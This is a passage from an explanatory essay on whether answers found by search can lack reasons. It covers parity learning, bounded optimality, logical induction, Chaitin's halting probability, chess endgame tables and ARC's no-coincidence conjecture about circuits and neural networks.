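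Mathematicians have also been wrong about this kind of question before. In *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, Trakhtenbrot (1984) describes how Sergei Yablonski claimed in 1959 to have proved that exhaustive search was unavoidable for constructing logical functions that need nearly the largest possible electrical circuits. Yablonski showed that any method of a certain restricted type would in effect generate every logical function. But he didn't show that this would take long, and Trakhtenbrot notes that a simple machine can print a sequence that generates them all at one bit per step.

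The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought Yablonski's claim was baseless, because Yablonski had considered only certain kinds of algorithm. He challenged his seminar with a much more familiar problem, multiplication. Almost everyone believed that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, as the school method does. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster way. The school method multiplies 10a + b by 10c + d using four products: ac, ad, bc and bd. Karatsuba worked out ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), then subtracted the first two from the third to get ad + bc, so he needed only three products. The same trick works on the two halves of longer numbers, and on the halves of those. For numbers of 1,024 digits, it reduces about a million small multiplications to about 59,000.

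Trakhtenbrot's other example is *linear programming*, the task of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. It was among the most famous problems that seemed to need exhaustive search until 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan published a method that is quick in every case.

These examples don't show that P = NP, and decades of failure to find a quick method for any NP-hard problem are reasonable evidence against it. But the limits people can prove are much weaker than the ones they believe in. *The program is still there* (2026), a preprint about searching for programs, cites a 2024 result by Brandt on deciding whether a string has a short program that prints it reasonably fast. Brandt proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, that the time this takes must grow faster than linearly with the length of the input, which is far from showing that it grows exponentially.

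### When the search disappears

A failed lookup in a random function lets a searcher rule out only the input she tried, but most problems let her rule out much more. *What's General-Purpose Search*, a LessWrong essay, gives the example of planning a trip to the grocery store. It points out that people start with the tightest constraint, perhaps a busy calendar, instead of listing complete plans and testing each one. That constraint eliminates most plans at once, and they leave details such as the exact route until later. The essay also describes a general way to generate hints by ignoring some constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full one.

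Sometimes the constraints remove the need to search. Suppose someone chooses a secret subset of 100 positions. She then labels 100-bit strings, using 1 if a string has an odd number of 1s in the secret positions and 0 if it has an even number. This is called a *parity rule*. There are 2^100 possible subsets, far too many to test one at a time.

A smaller example with three positions shows how to avoid this. Write s₁ = 1 if the first position is in the secret subset and s₁ = 0 if not, and likewise for s₂ and s₃. Each labelled string then gives an equation, in which 1 + 1 counts as 0 because only odd and even matter:

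| String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the secret positions are the first and third.

The same method, *Gaussian elimination*, works for 100 positions. Each equation that doesn't follow from earlier ones halves the number of possible subsets, and the equations describe the remaining subsets without listing them. With 110 random strings, the equations have an over 99.9 per cent chance of identifying the subset, and solving them takes about a million simple steps. So a task can have a huge number of candidate answers and still be solvable without searching through them.

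### Training on parity

Training works poorly on the same problem because any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, even if their subsets differ by a single position. A guess that is right about 99 of the 100 positions therefore labels strings no better than a coin toss, and its error rate doesn't show that it is close. Training relies on small changes that reduce the error, and here there are usually none.

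The main theorem here is about learners that use *statistical queries*. Such a learner can't use individual examples. It can only query averages over all of them, such as how often the label is 1 when the first bit is 1, and each answer may be wrong by up to some tolerance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states informally that learning arbitrary parity rules this way requires either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. With a tolerance of τ, one query can noticeably test only about 1/τ² rules. If τ is a thousandth, that is a million rules out of 2^100, so the learner needs around 10^24 queries. The theorem doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, which uses each example exactly to form equations that averaging would destroy.

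The theorem applies to training because training adjusts a network using a *gradient*, which is an average over examples of how the error changes with each adjustable number. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), methods that use approximate gradients therefore count as statistical-query methods. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion directly. When the target comes from a large family of uncorrelated functions, the gradient's sensitivity to the target shrinks in proportion to the size of the family. With 2^100 parity rules, the gradient is almost the same whichever is the target.

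The theorem allows an opponent to choose the errors in the answers, whereas the errors in ordinary training come from random sampling. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to ordinary training as it stands. Earlier work even implies that training can learn any parity rule if the gradients are accurate and the network's design and starting point are contrived enough to make it carry out Gaussian elimination. In that case, the designer has in effect put the principled method into the network beforehand.

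Ordinary training still fails in practice. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* reports that standard methods can't learn the parity of the whole string once it is moderately long, although a programmer could write that rule in one line. Rules that involve only a few positions are easier. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, so a computer can try them all. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) finds that ordinary training can learn such rules nearly as fast as any statistical-query method could, but that is not much faster than exhaustive search.

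On parity, therefore, a principled method succeeds where training fails, which is the reverse of what quila feared. Training can still help indirectly. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) studies small datasets that follow a short rule, for which listing programs takes too long and training a network takes too many examples. It uses a language model already trained on other material to suggest programs, then runs each one on the data to see whether it works. The final choice still depends on the check, as in Levin's method, but the programs to try come from the language model.

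The advantage of Gaussian elimination depends on correct labels, because a single wrong equation can spoil the whole solution. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a set of 100 examples is free of errors about once in 170 attempts, so a solver could keep drawing new sets until the resulting rule did well on further examples. With 1,000 positions, an error-free set would turn up only about once in 2 × 10^22 attempts. The fastest method that *From Approximation to Emergence* describes for noisy parity, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, is faster than trying every subset but still takes far longer than elimination does on clean data.

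## Can ideal reasoning be defined for a thinker with limited time?

An ideal of reasoning for thinkers with limited time has to count time as part of the problem. The rules of chess determine which move is best, but a player with five minutes left on her clock can't work out everything that follows from them. She has to form an opinion of each move before she has finished analysing it, and she has to decide when to stop. Bayes' theorem doesn't help her do either, because it assumes logical omniscience. Nor does universal search, because its constant factors make it take far longer than any chess clock allows.

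### Paying for thought

I. J. Good, who proved that free information never looks harmful in advance, also considered the case where thinking uses resources. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian quote his 1971 definition of "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs".

Suppose the player thinks that move A gives her a 60 per cent chance of winning and move B 50 per cent. She believes that another minute spent on B has a 20 per cent chance of raising her estimate for it to 80 per cent, and will otherwise lower it to 42.5 per cent. She would switch to B only in the first case, so the extra thought would raise her chance of winning by an average of 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.04, or four percentage points. She should keep thinking if having a minute less on her clock lowers her chance of winning by one point, but play A now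 if it lowers it by five.

Computer scientists call this *metareasoning*, reasoning about which reasoning to do. It leads to a regress. The player needed the 20 per cent figure, and estimating it carefully might take another minute. Deciding whether the estimate is worth that minute also takes time. If she insists on justifying every step before she takes it, she will lose on time without making a move.

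Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald dealt with this in the late 1980s by doing part of the metareasoning in advance. Their programs could then quickly estimate, in the middle of a problem, how much one more computation was likely to change the choice. Russell and his later co-author Devika Subramanian think such shortcuts are useful, but see no reason to think they are optimal. Finding the optimal series of computations is often harder than the original problem. For a chess player with five minutes to move, it would mean finding which of all the analyses that fit into that time ends in the best move.

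### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what they ask for. They do not require the best move, or the best series of thoughts about the move, but the best program. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the same range of situations. In symbols, the ideal program is

l_opt = the program l that maximises V(l, M, **E**),

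where M is the machine, **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the average score that l earns when M runs it in them. Because V depends on what the program actually does, and when, it automatically includes the cost of thinking. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long scores nothing.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules for making some decision. The first takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the second takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The machine runs its rules in a fixed order. When time runs out, it acts on the best rule it has finished, and it earns nothing if it has finished none. The best program depends on the deadline:

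| Program | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule only | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second rule only | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third rule only | 0.21 | 0 | 0.7 |
| First, then second | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| First, then third | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The designer works out beforehand how long the machine should think. The machine runs its program without considering that question or having to justify the program, so there is no regress.

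Someone still has to find the program, and in small cases there is a principled way to do it. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads the postcodes on letters, with 40 neural networks of different speeds and accuracies to choose from. They proved that some optimal sequence runs the networks in order of increasing accuracy, which leaves 2^40 sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. A method that builds up a table of the best partial sequences needs only about a million steps to search them. At six letters a minute, the resulting sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

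Nothing like this is available for chess. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them must be the best under tournament conditions, but no one has identified it. In principle, someone could find it by playing every program against a large enough set of opponents. Russell and Subramanian expect the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane" and learning to play a large part in discovering them.

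This is close to quila's worry. Bounded optimality is a precise standard, and some program always meets it, but there may be no argument that leads to that program, and no explanation of why it is the best one except that the others do worse. The standard defines an ideal choice of program rather than an ideal way of reasoning, and search may be the only way to make that choice.

Two of their results make the search easier. First, if a learner finds rules within 0.01 of the best available and estimates each rule's quality to within 0.005, the program assembled from them falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02. Second, a program that works for any deadline can be built from the best programs for fixed deadlines, provided those are already available. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then those for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, on a machine four times as fast. If time runs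 out after 5 seconds, the faster machine has done 20 seconds' worth of work, which is enough to finish the programs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, so its answer is at least as good as that of a program designed for 5 seconds.

The definition also depends heavily on the set of environments. If **E** contains a single maze, the best program prints the route out of that maze without any reasoning. Reasoning is worthwhile only when a program faces a wide range of problems, and the probabilities of those problems play the same role as a prior. Bounded optimality therefore still requires an inductive bias.

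### A market in unproved statements

A standard for whole programs does not specify what a good thinker should believe halfway through a calculation. For example, a logically omniscient thinker would already know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Ian Hacking's repair lets an ordinary thinker be unsure until she has done the calculation, but does not specify how unsure she should be. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to determine this, based on a stock market.

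Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in some formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner aims to set good prices long before the proofs appear.

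A *trader* is a program that produces a strategy each day for how many shares to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. A trader is efficient if it takes no more steps on day n than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every labelling of the statements as true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all days and all such labellings, its losses never exceed some fixed amount but its gains can grow without limit.

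Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the deductive process then outputs a proof that at least one of the statements is true, the holdings are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one it is. A trader who could repeat this forever would exploit the market.

A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it. The criterion is a weaker version of the requirement to avoid Dutch books. Anyone who knows a theorem that you don't can make a Dutch book against you, so only a logically omniscient thinker could meet the original requirement. Limiting the bookmaker to efficient strategies and allowing finite losses makes the requirement possible to meet. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any deductive process, some computable series of prices meets the criterion.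 *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same theorem, describes the method as a partial solution.

### Betting on pi

Let the statement for day n be "digit number 10^n of pi is a 7". Anyone can write these statements down quickly, but the digits soon become too hard to calculate. Nobody has worked out digit number 10^20.

Suppose the market keeps pricing these statements at 25 cents, and that about one in ten turns out to be true. A trader who starts with $1 can profit by selling shares in them. On each share she gains 25 cents if the statement is false and loses 75 cents if it is true. Each time, she sells just enough shares to lose a tenth of her money if the digit is a 7, so she gains a thirtieth if it isn't. She then waits for the deductive process to settle the digit before she sells again. Over ten digits with one 7, her money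 grows by a factor of 0.9 × (31/30)^9, or about 1.21. After a hundred digits with ten 7s, she has about $6.70. She can never lose more than her original dollar, and her winnings have no limit, so she exploits the market.

A market that meets the criterion therefore can't keep charging 25 cents. If it charged 5 cents, a similar trader would profit by buying. At 10 cents, neither buying nor selling is profitable, unless a trader can tell which digits are more likely to be 7s. The exact theorem is that if one in ten of the statements is true, and the same holds for every subsequence that an efficient rule could pick out, even using the market's prices, then the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 10 cents. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi meet this condition, though they appear to. Once the deductive process settles a particular digit, the price of the statement about it moves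 towards $0 or $1.

### What the market is sure to learn

The same criterion implies many other good properties. The price of every statement eventually settles, because if it kept swinging forever, a trader could exploit it by buying low and selling high. The final prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and refutable statements at $0.

More surprisingly, the market learns some patterns before anyone can prove them. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists, and the program takes longer and longer to run on later inputs. The only way to prove the claim for a given input is to run the program until it finishes. Yet for all large enough n, the market prices the claim about the nth input close to $1 by day n, however long the proof will take. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying the underpriced shares and wait for them to pay.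 Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after enough of them had turned out to be right.

The market is also well calibrated in the long run. About 80 per cent of the statements it prices at about 80 cents are true, provided that this proportion converges. It may not converge if the statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single hard-to-compute digit of pi decides the truth of each whole group. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement, but after a billion in a row have turned out true, the market looks very badly calibrated.

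A reasoner cannot be expected to become certain of every truth. If a program never finishes but the axioms can't prove this, the price of "this program never finishes" stays below $1 for ever. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can become certain of every true generalisation as it checks every case and also have beliefs that are consistent in the limit.

### How the prices come about

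The algorithm that sets the prices goes through a list of all efficient traders. On day n, it takes the first n, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader, with less weight for those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^-n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The total gain over all days is therefore less than $1, so the large trader can't exploit the market, and neither can any trader it contains.

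Such prices always exist because traders have to react smoothly to prices. Without this rule, there might be no such price for a statement like "my price today is below 50 cents". This statement is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would buy or sell at every price. If the trader's orders change smoothly instead, they must pass through zero at some price.

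This resembles Solomonoff induction, with traders in place of predictors, but a computer can carry it out. Putnam's argument doesn't refute it, because the market has more computing time than the traders it has to withstand. A trader with enough computing time to run a copy of the algorithm could still beat it.

The algorithm finds each day's prices by going through possible lists of prices and testing each one. If the traders deal in 100 unrelated statements, there are over 10^200 possible lists even with prices rounded to the nearest cent, and each test has to cover the 2^100 ways in which the statements could be true or false.

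### Good beliefs, but when?

The larger problem is that the guarantees include no useful deadlines. The weights in the construction imply that a trader in thousandth place on the list, starting with $1, might make almost 3 × 2^1,001 dollars before the market has to stop it. The trader who sold shares in digits of pi would need about 37,000 settled digits to win that much. If digit number 10^n took 10^n days to settle, digit number 10^13 would take 27 billion years. Another trader might force the price down much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

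The criterion is even more permissive. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. For example, it could price "1 + 1 = 2" at a cent for the first billion years. So the criterion doesn't rule out any belief on any particular day, or over the finite number of days that matter to a chess player or anyone else.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm shows that good reasoning about unproved statements has a consistent definition that a computer can satisfy, which was not obvious before. As a candidate for the ideal procedure, it is justified in advance but not feasible to run.

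It also leaves out metareasoning. The algorithm assigns prices to all statements without choosing which questions deserve more work. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer took a step towards decisions with what they call *bounded rational inductive agents*. Such an agent faces an endless series of choices. Its hypotheses are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, and may ignore it only if the rewards fall short of what it promised. The agent must also not overestimate its own rewards on average.

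Agents of this kind learn, as a logical inductor would, that a ticket paying $1 if a hard-to-compute digit of pi is a 7 is worth about 10 cents. But the guarantees again apply only in the long run, which a thinker with one important decision to make doesn't have. Repeated testing is also dangerous when one bad choice can't be undone.

### Should the standard bend to the thinker?

Philosophers disagree about whether limited thinkers need standards of their own. In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes argues that they do. He imagines a true theorem that is extremely hard to prove. A thinker without limits would prove it and believe it, but Hughes can't prove it, so he thinks it is rational for him to suspend judgement. Similarly, if a large body of evidence makes rain in Paris exactly 67.745 per cent likely, he thinks it can be rational for him to believe only that the chance is between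 50 and 80 per cent.

His explanation is that it is rational to have a belief on a question if you can form one in a way that reliably gets the answer right, and that you should suspend judgement if you can't. Other philosophers relax the Bayesian rules instead, or follow the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in defending quick rules of thumb that work well in particular environments.

Hughes's proposal fits ordinary judgements better than the ideal norms do, because the ideal norms count a careful scientist and a conspiracy theorist as equally irrational if neither meets them. But a chess player can't suspend judgement about every move, because she has to play one. Hughes's account so far covers only belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement, though he hopes to extend it to degrees of belief. Logical induction suggests what an extension might look like, since a price of 10 cents for a statement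 about a digit of pi is reliable in the sense that about one in ten such statements is true.

The main objection is that what a thinker "can" do depends on which limitations are treated as fixed. Hughes admits that he could prove the theorem if he studied mathematics for years and took drugs that nobody has invented yet, so his verdict depends on treating his present education as fixed. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* argues that every non-ideal standard has this weakness, because someone has to choose which limitations to excuse, no choice is uniquely correct, and the choice therefore rests on social convention. On this view, only ideal standards avoid the problem, because they excuse no cognitive limitations. Hughes rejects the idea that standards for limited thinkers are mere conventions, and argues that his theory better explains the cases that seem to support that idea.

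Bounded optimality makes the disagreement more precise. Once someone has specified a machine, a set of environments and a scoring rule, which program does best is a mathematical fact, so any convention lies in the specification. A chess player's "machine" could be her brain as it is tonight or as it would be after ten years of training, and the best program for one may be useless to the other. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* seems right to claim that nothing in the theory of rationality picks out one of these. A standard that ignores her limits avoids the choice, but it requires only that she play the best move. Any advice she could use in the next five minutes has to take her clock and her training as given.

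## Can an answer be right for no reason?

quila feared that an answer which only search can find has no "reason" behind it, and the best chess program for a given computer may be an answer of this kind. Whether such answers exist depends on what counts as a reason. Some people would accept only a proof. Others want an explanation short enough to follow, which many proofs are not. Mathematicians also use *heuristic arguments*, which give a reason to expect a statement to hold but fall short of proof, and which further considerations can overturn.

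### Proofs that nobody can read

When a search through finitely many cases finishes, its record is a proof of the result. Suppose each whole number from 1 up to some limit must be coloured red or blue, so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed by computer that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their proof filled about 200 terabytes, because it records how the computer eliminated every possible colouring. Another program checked it. The proof leaves no real doubt, but it explains very little about what makes 7,825 special.

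So no completed search gives an answer that lacks a proof. The more serious claim is that some answers have no short explanation. This is true if "explanation" means a proof. Suppose every valid statement of n characters in first-order logic had a proof of at most 2^(2^n) characters. A program could then check every string up to that length and report "not valid" if none of them was a proof of the statement. That would solve the decision problem for first-order logic, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any other limit that a program can calculate from n.

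A statement can also have a good heuristic argument but perhaps no proof. The mathematician John Conway considered a rule that multiplies an even number by one and a half, and takes three quarters of an odd number, rounded to the nearest whole number. Starting from 8, this gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, 51 and so on. If even and odd numbers turn up about equally often, each pair of steps multiplies the number by roughly 9/8, so the sequence should grow without limit and never return to 8. Nobody has proved this, and Conway suspected that no proof exists.

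### Chaitin's number

Gregory Chaitin found facts that seem to be true for no reason of any kind. His example uses the universal machine described earlier, which reads coin tosses in place of a program. It reads another toss whenever it needs one, and it either eventually stops or runs forever. The *halting probability*, which Chaitin called Ω, is the chance that it stops. For a given machine, Ω is a definite number between 0 and 1, with a binary expansion.

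Anyone who knew the first 20 bits of Ω could work out which programs of up to 20 bits ever finish, much as they could from a count of the programs that finish. They would run all programs side by side, adding 2^(−length) to a total whenever one finished, until the total passed the number those 20 bits represent. No other program of 20 bits or fewer could finish after that, because it would add at least 2^(−20) and push the total above Ω.

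It follows that no short program can print many bits of Ω. Suppose a 500-bit program printed the first million. With a few more instructions, it could find out what every program of up to a million bits prints, and then print something that none of them does. But this new program would be much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Chaitin proved a matching limit for mathematics. If a set of true axioms takes N bits to write down, it can be used to prove the values of at most N bits of Ω, plus a constant that depends on the machine. Proving many more bits requires new axioms, and there is little better choice than to add the bits themselves as axioms.

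This is what Chaitin means by calling the bits "true for no reason". Nothing much simpler than the bits implies them. Heuristic arguments don't help either, because the bits pass every computable test for randomness. He also constructed an equation with about 17,000 unknowns and one adjustable number, k. It has infinitely many whole-number solutions if the kth bit of Ω is 1, and finitely many if it is 0, so even questions about ordinary equations can have answers that are true for no reason.

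The logicians Panu Raatikainen and Torkel Franzén objected that Chaitin reads too much into his theorem. Chaitin has compared it to the impossibility of getting a twenty-pound theorem out of ten pounds of axioms. But Franzén pointed out that simple axioms do have complicated consequences. For example, the principle that everything equals itself implies "n = n" even if n has a million random digits. Chaitin's limit applies to special kinds of statement, such as those about the bits of Ω. It also depends on the machine used to define Ω. In 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu worked out the first 64 bits of Ω for one machine, but Robert Solovay had already constructed another for which the standard axioms of mathematics settle no bits at all.

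Each bit of Ω does have a reason in a looser sense, because it depends on which programs finish, but no finite argument would let anyone know the bit. For quila's purposes, the main problem with the example is that it is not a case where training succeeds and reasoning fails. Search does no better than reasoning here, because no program prints all the bits of Ω and nobody could check a guess.

### Chess endings

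Chess endings come closer to what quila had in mind, because computers have the answers and people can't explain them. An *endgame table* lists the result of every position with a small number of pieces, assuming perfect play. To build one, a computer works backwards:

- It marks every checkmate as lost for the player whose king is trapped.
- It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
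- It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

It repeats the last two steps until they add nothing new, and the positions that remain are draws. This is much like breadth-first search from the exit of a maze, and the same kind of proof shows that it works.

With six pieces on the board, counting the kings, the longest forced checkmate takes 262 moves. Researchers at Moscow State University computed tables for seven pieces on a supercomputer in 2012, and the longest checkmate in the seven-piece tables takes 549. (These figures ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

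After looking at the winning moves in one of the very long six-piece endings, the Dutch writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would play it no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. Even some short endings are harder than they look. In the 1970s Walter Browne, six times champion of the United States, bet that he could win with a queen against a computer that had a rook and defended using a table computed by Ken Thompson. Textbooks treated this as a routine win. Browne failed to win within fifty moves, studied the ending, and won the rematch on the fiftieth move. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote several books that extract usable principles from such tables. People can therefore explain parts of the tables, though nobody has explained the 549-move win.

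In another sense, the tables, unlike Ω, already have a short explanation. The rules of chess and the instructions for working backwards fit on a few pages and together determine every entry. Players lack an explanation that is both short and quick to use, and nobody has shown that there isn't one. Such proofs are hard in general. Discover Magazine's *What A Mathematical Formula Can Teach Us About Coincidence* describes a theorem of logic that rules out any general way to know whether an explanation for a pattern is the deepest there is. Limiting the time an explanation may take makes the question finite, but answering it directly would mean testing every short program.

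### Gowers on coincidences

Many mathematicians have the opposite intuition, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) calls this the *no-coincidence principle*. By a reason he means an argument that would make the fact unsurprising, whether or not it is a proof.

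He uses the principle to explain why mathematicians are confident that every digit appears equally often in pi, although nobody has proved it. If 7s eventually stopped appearing, there would have to be a reason. Nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits, but people have calculated 62.8 trillion digits and seen no sign of one. So there is probably no such reason, and therefore no bias.

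The weaker step in this argument is the claim that we would have noticed. Gowers gives his own example of how it can fail. If you raise e to the power of π√163, you get

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

Someone who had calculated only the first twelve decimal places of e^(π√163) might reasonably conclude that it was a whole number. It isn't, but there is a reason it comes so close. It equals 640,320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms.

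Another intuition failed in 2024, when three mathematicians refuted the *bunkbed conjecture*. The conjecture concerns two identical mazes, one above the other, with ladders between some matching junctions and passages blocked at random. It holds that you are always at least as likely to be able to reach a given junction on your own level as the matching one on the other level. Quanta Magazine (2024) quotes the graph theorist Maria Chudnovsky as saying that everything "our brain tells us" suggests it should be true. The mathematicians adapted an earlier construction to build a counterexample with 7,222 junctions on each level. The conjecture therefore fails for a reason, which most people had missed, so its failure counts against mathematicians' confidence but not against Gowers's principle.

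It is hard to see what would count against the principle that every coincidence has a reason. If nobody can explain a coincidence, defenders of the principle can always say that the reason is still undiscovered. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, calls the principle unproved and unprovable.

Smaller coincidences clearly don't need a reason. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added them to a million, and got 1,006,441. Only about 7 per cent of numbers of that size are prime, but this one is. You can prove this by checking that no smaller number except 1 divides it, and nobody expects a deeper explanation. Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation*, quotes the philosopher Michael Potter, who thought that accidental truths in mathematics would offend anyone who believes in an ordered universe, but that this is no reason to deny they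 exist.

Jacob Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests judging whether a coincidence is outrageous by comparing its probability with the length of its description. There are 1,024 possible 10-bit descriptions, so if each describes something with a 1 per cent chance of happening, about ten should come true by luck. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is so unlikely that we would not expect even one description of that length to come true by luck.

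### A version that could be false

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tried to turn Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture. The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, which pass a row of bits through layers of small gates. Each gate takes three bits and outputs three bits, and it never gives the same output for two different inputs, so you could run the circuit backwards. A circuit with 3n bits has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

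This property should be extraordinarily rare. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled all possible strings at random, each of those inputs would have a chance of about 2^-n of producing n zeros at the end. The chance that none of them does is roughly

(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, this is about 1 in 10^455,000. Under ARC's suggested way of drawing random circuits, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of that size, so it is extremely unlikely that even one of them has property P by luck. But some do have it, such as the circuit that flips every bit, which turns any string that ends in zeros into one that ends in ones.

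The conjecture is that there is a quick checking program, V, that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and does two things:

- For every circuit that has property P, some advice makes V accept, and its length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice can be a heuristic argument. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest. Then only the 2^n settings of the middle bits matter, and each has a 2^-n chance of producing n zeros, so the chance that the circuit has property P rises to 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Advice that points this out should be enough for V to accept the circuit, even though most circuits of this kind don't have the property.

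The conjecture would be much less plausible if it required V never to make a mistake. A programmer can turn any puzzle with switches and conditions into a circuit that flips its last n bits unless the first n bits solve the puzzle. This circuit has property P exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A V that never accepted a circuit without the property would therefore provide short proofs that unsolvable puzzles have no solution, and the conjecture would become equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. The conjecture depends on the hope that allowing errors on 1 per cent of random circuits makes a large difference.

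### The evidence so far

The conjecture is still open. Even if it is true, ARC expects that no one can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because there seems to be no way to rule out that some unexplained circuit has property P by luck.

Some of the assumptions behind it look sound. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that nobody can shrink a typical random reversible circuit by more than a modest factor, which suggests that most random circuits have no structure for the advice to describe. Eric Neyman, also of ARC, reports that in experiments with small circuits, those with property P had an obvious structure that explained it. But one would expect explanations to be easy to see in small circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given one further assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions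 of itself. This also helps sceptics, because under that assumption, refuting any of the stronger versions would refute the original.

ARC is interested in the conjecture because it hopes to explain the behaviour of neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose testing the conjecture on networks with random weights, and identify which kinds behave enough like random functions to be suitable. They argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models.

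More recent work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to estimate a network's average output by deduction. *Competing with sampling* compares this with ordinary sampling. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, someone sampling it concludes that it nearly always outputs 1, in effect inferring that there is some reason for this without finding it. ARC wants a method that counts those hundred results but assumes nothing about other inputs until it has an explanation that covers them.

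Even then, ARC doesn't expect everything to have an explanation. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits will output 1 half the time, but it does so 49 per cent of the time. Perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings happen to give 1. An explanation could show why the other 90 bits make no difference, but the remaining discrepancy is luck, and someone has to count the cases to find it.

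Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, have made this work for simple networks with random weights. Their method calculates approximate statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across a wide range of compute limits, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But these networks were untrained, so the result doesn't test whether learned structure always has an explanation. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding and using such structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

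The same essay discusses a case where a reason exists but nobody can find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the code reveals anything beyond what the program outputs. The original program and the random choices used to scramble it would be a short and complete explanation of the scrambled version, but someone who had only the scrambled code could not recover that explanation. So even if the no-coincidence conjecture is true, a searcher may have no practical way to learn why her answer is right. For this reason, ARC wants to watch networks during training and record structure as it forms.

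### Answers that machines found

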